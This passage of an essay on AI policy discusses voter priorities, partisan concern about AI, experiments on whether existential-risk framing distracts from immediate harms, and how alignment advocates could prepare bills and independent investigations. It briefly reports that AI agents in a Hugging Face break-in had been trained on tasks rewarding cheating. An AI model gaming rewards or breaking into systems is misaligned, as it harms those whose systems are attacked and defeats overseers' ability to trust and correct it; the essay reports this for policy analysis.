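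The shocks of 2026 had still not made AI a top issue for voters, although a disaster that killed people might. Before the November midterm elections, a Gallup poll found that voters cared most about the economy, healthcare and the war with Iran (Saad, *The Issues Voters Say Matter Most This Midterm*, 2026). EconoTimes' *Costs and Health Care Lead Voter Concerns Before U.S. Midterms* (2026) cites another survey in which the economy and living costs were well ahead of AI.

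Concern about AI may also be becoming more partisan. The share of liberals concerned about AI ending humanity rose from 42% in 2023 to 61% in 2026, while the share of conservatives barely changed, from 45% to 44%, according to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*. AP-NORC found that 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans said AI was developing too quickly. A shock that alarms mainly one party's voters could increase overall attention to AI and still make a law harder to pass.

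### Experiments on whether one fear displaces another

Critics have long accused the AI safety movement of distracting people from harms that AI already causes. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three online experiments that tested this claim between February and June 2024. There were 10,800 participants, 1,500 of them British and the rest American.

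Some participants read five news headlines and short introductions about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. Others read about AI's immediate harms or its benefits, and a control group read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that they would differ only in content. Participants rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes. In the later experiments, they also rated how likely and how serious those outcomes were.

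The headlines about existential risk raised people's ratings of AI's ability to cause an existential catastrophe by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. The headlines did not consistently reduce concern about immediate harms. In the second experiment, participants who had read them rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, but this difference narrowly missed statistical significance after correction for multiple tests, and the third and largest experiment did not reproduce it. In every group, people thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and more likely to do so.

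This gives some support to the view that concern about one AI risk adds to concern about others instead of displacing it. But the mismatch claim is about the opposite direction, in which an immediate harm displaces concern about misalignment. Some participants in the experiments read only about immediate harms, so comparing their ratings of existential risk with the control group's in the published data could help to test this. In the paper, Hoes and Gilardi discuss only the effects of the existential headlines.

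Even that comparison would leave out the most important mechanism, which is competition for institutions' limited time. A committee can't hold two hearings at once, even if each of its members gives both risks the highest rating. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research, similarly says that the experiments are evidence against distraction in individuals but don't show what happens to institutions' agendas, funding and regulatory attention. Five headlines are also a very weak substitute for a disaster.

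Nobody seems to have published an experiment that varies the kind of AI incident and measures which policies people want. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of public opinion in seven countries, varied the features of the policies instead. It found that people preferred rules that put safety first, gave governments authority and involved international coordination. Philip Tetlock's forecasting study comes closer because it compared how sceptics would react to different events, but it measured their estimates of risk rather than their choice of policy.

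A better experiment would describe to every participant a disaster with the same number of deaths, and vary only whether a terrorist, a malfunction or a misaligned agent had caused it. Participants would then divide a fixed budget between several policies. Running the experiment with legislators' staff would be more useful than with the general public, though much harder to arrange.

### Preparing before the next shock

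Advocates of alignment policy can have a proposal ready before a disaster, as Estes Kefauver and Ted Lieu did, though they can't choose which disaster comes first. A useful draft would name the agency responsible, specify which systems the rules cover and estimate what enforcement would cost. Barnett and Scher want governments to build the ability to halt AI development before there is political support for using it. Their list of about 400 research questions includes what an emergency plan should contain to limit the immediate harm and help people learn the right lessons.

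Advocates can also attach alignment measures to misuse bills. This partly solves the one-law problem, because a single law can deal with both risks. The addition could be small, such as extending a reporting duty to AI attacks that no person ordered. A larger addition, such as a ban on superintelligence, would give opponents a reason to block the whole bill, and victims of the disaster might reasonably resent the delay.

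Independent investigation matters because the cause of an AI incident is easy to dispute. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares compare AI with spaceflight. After a fire killed the crew of Apollo 1 in 1967, NASA's engineers traced the probable causes to particular wires, a leaking coolant line and the pure oxygen in the cabin. Six of the seven missions later sent to land on the Moon succeeded. By contrast, Yudkowsky and Soares argue, AI companies respond to bad behaviour by retraining the model until the behaviour becomes rare, without finding out what went wrong inside the model.

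The investigations of the Hugging Face break-in identified training tasks that had rewarded cheating. But they relied heavily on what the agents had written, and nobody could point to the part of the model responsible the way NASA could point to a wire. An outside investigator would at least be easier to believe than the company. In Quinnipiac's September poll, 74% of Americans had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies. Politicians would not be ideal judges either, because 39% of adults in the AP-NORC poll trusted neither party to handle AI well. Governments would do better to decide before a disaster who will investigate and what records companies must keep.

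After any disaster, people will be tempted to say that it proves what they already believed. Some people in AI safety worry that others will stop listening if the field raises too many alarms, and that researchers who think the stakes are enormous have a motive to exaggerate weak evidence. If a terrorist used an obedient model to make a weapon, an advocate who called this misalignment would be wrong, and opponents could use the mistake to discredit better evidence later. The advocate could honestly say that the attack showed how much damage AI can do but nothing about the model's aims, and that inspectors already planning to examine such models should check for both misuse and misalignment risks. Researchers could make this easier by publishing in advance a list of events they would and would not count as evidence of misalignment.
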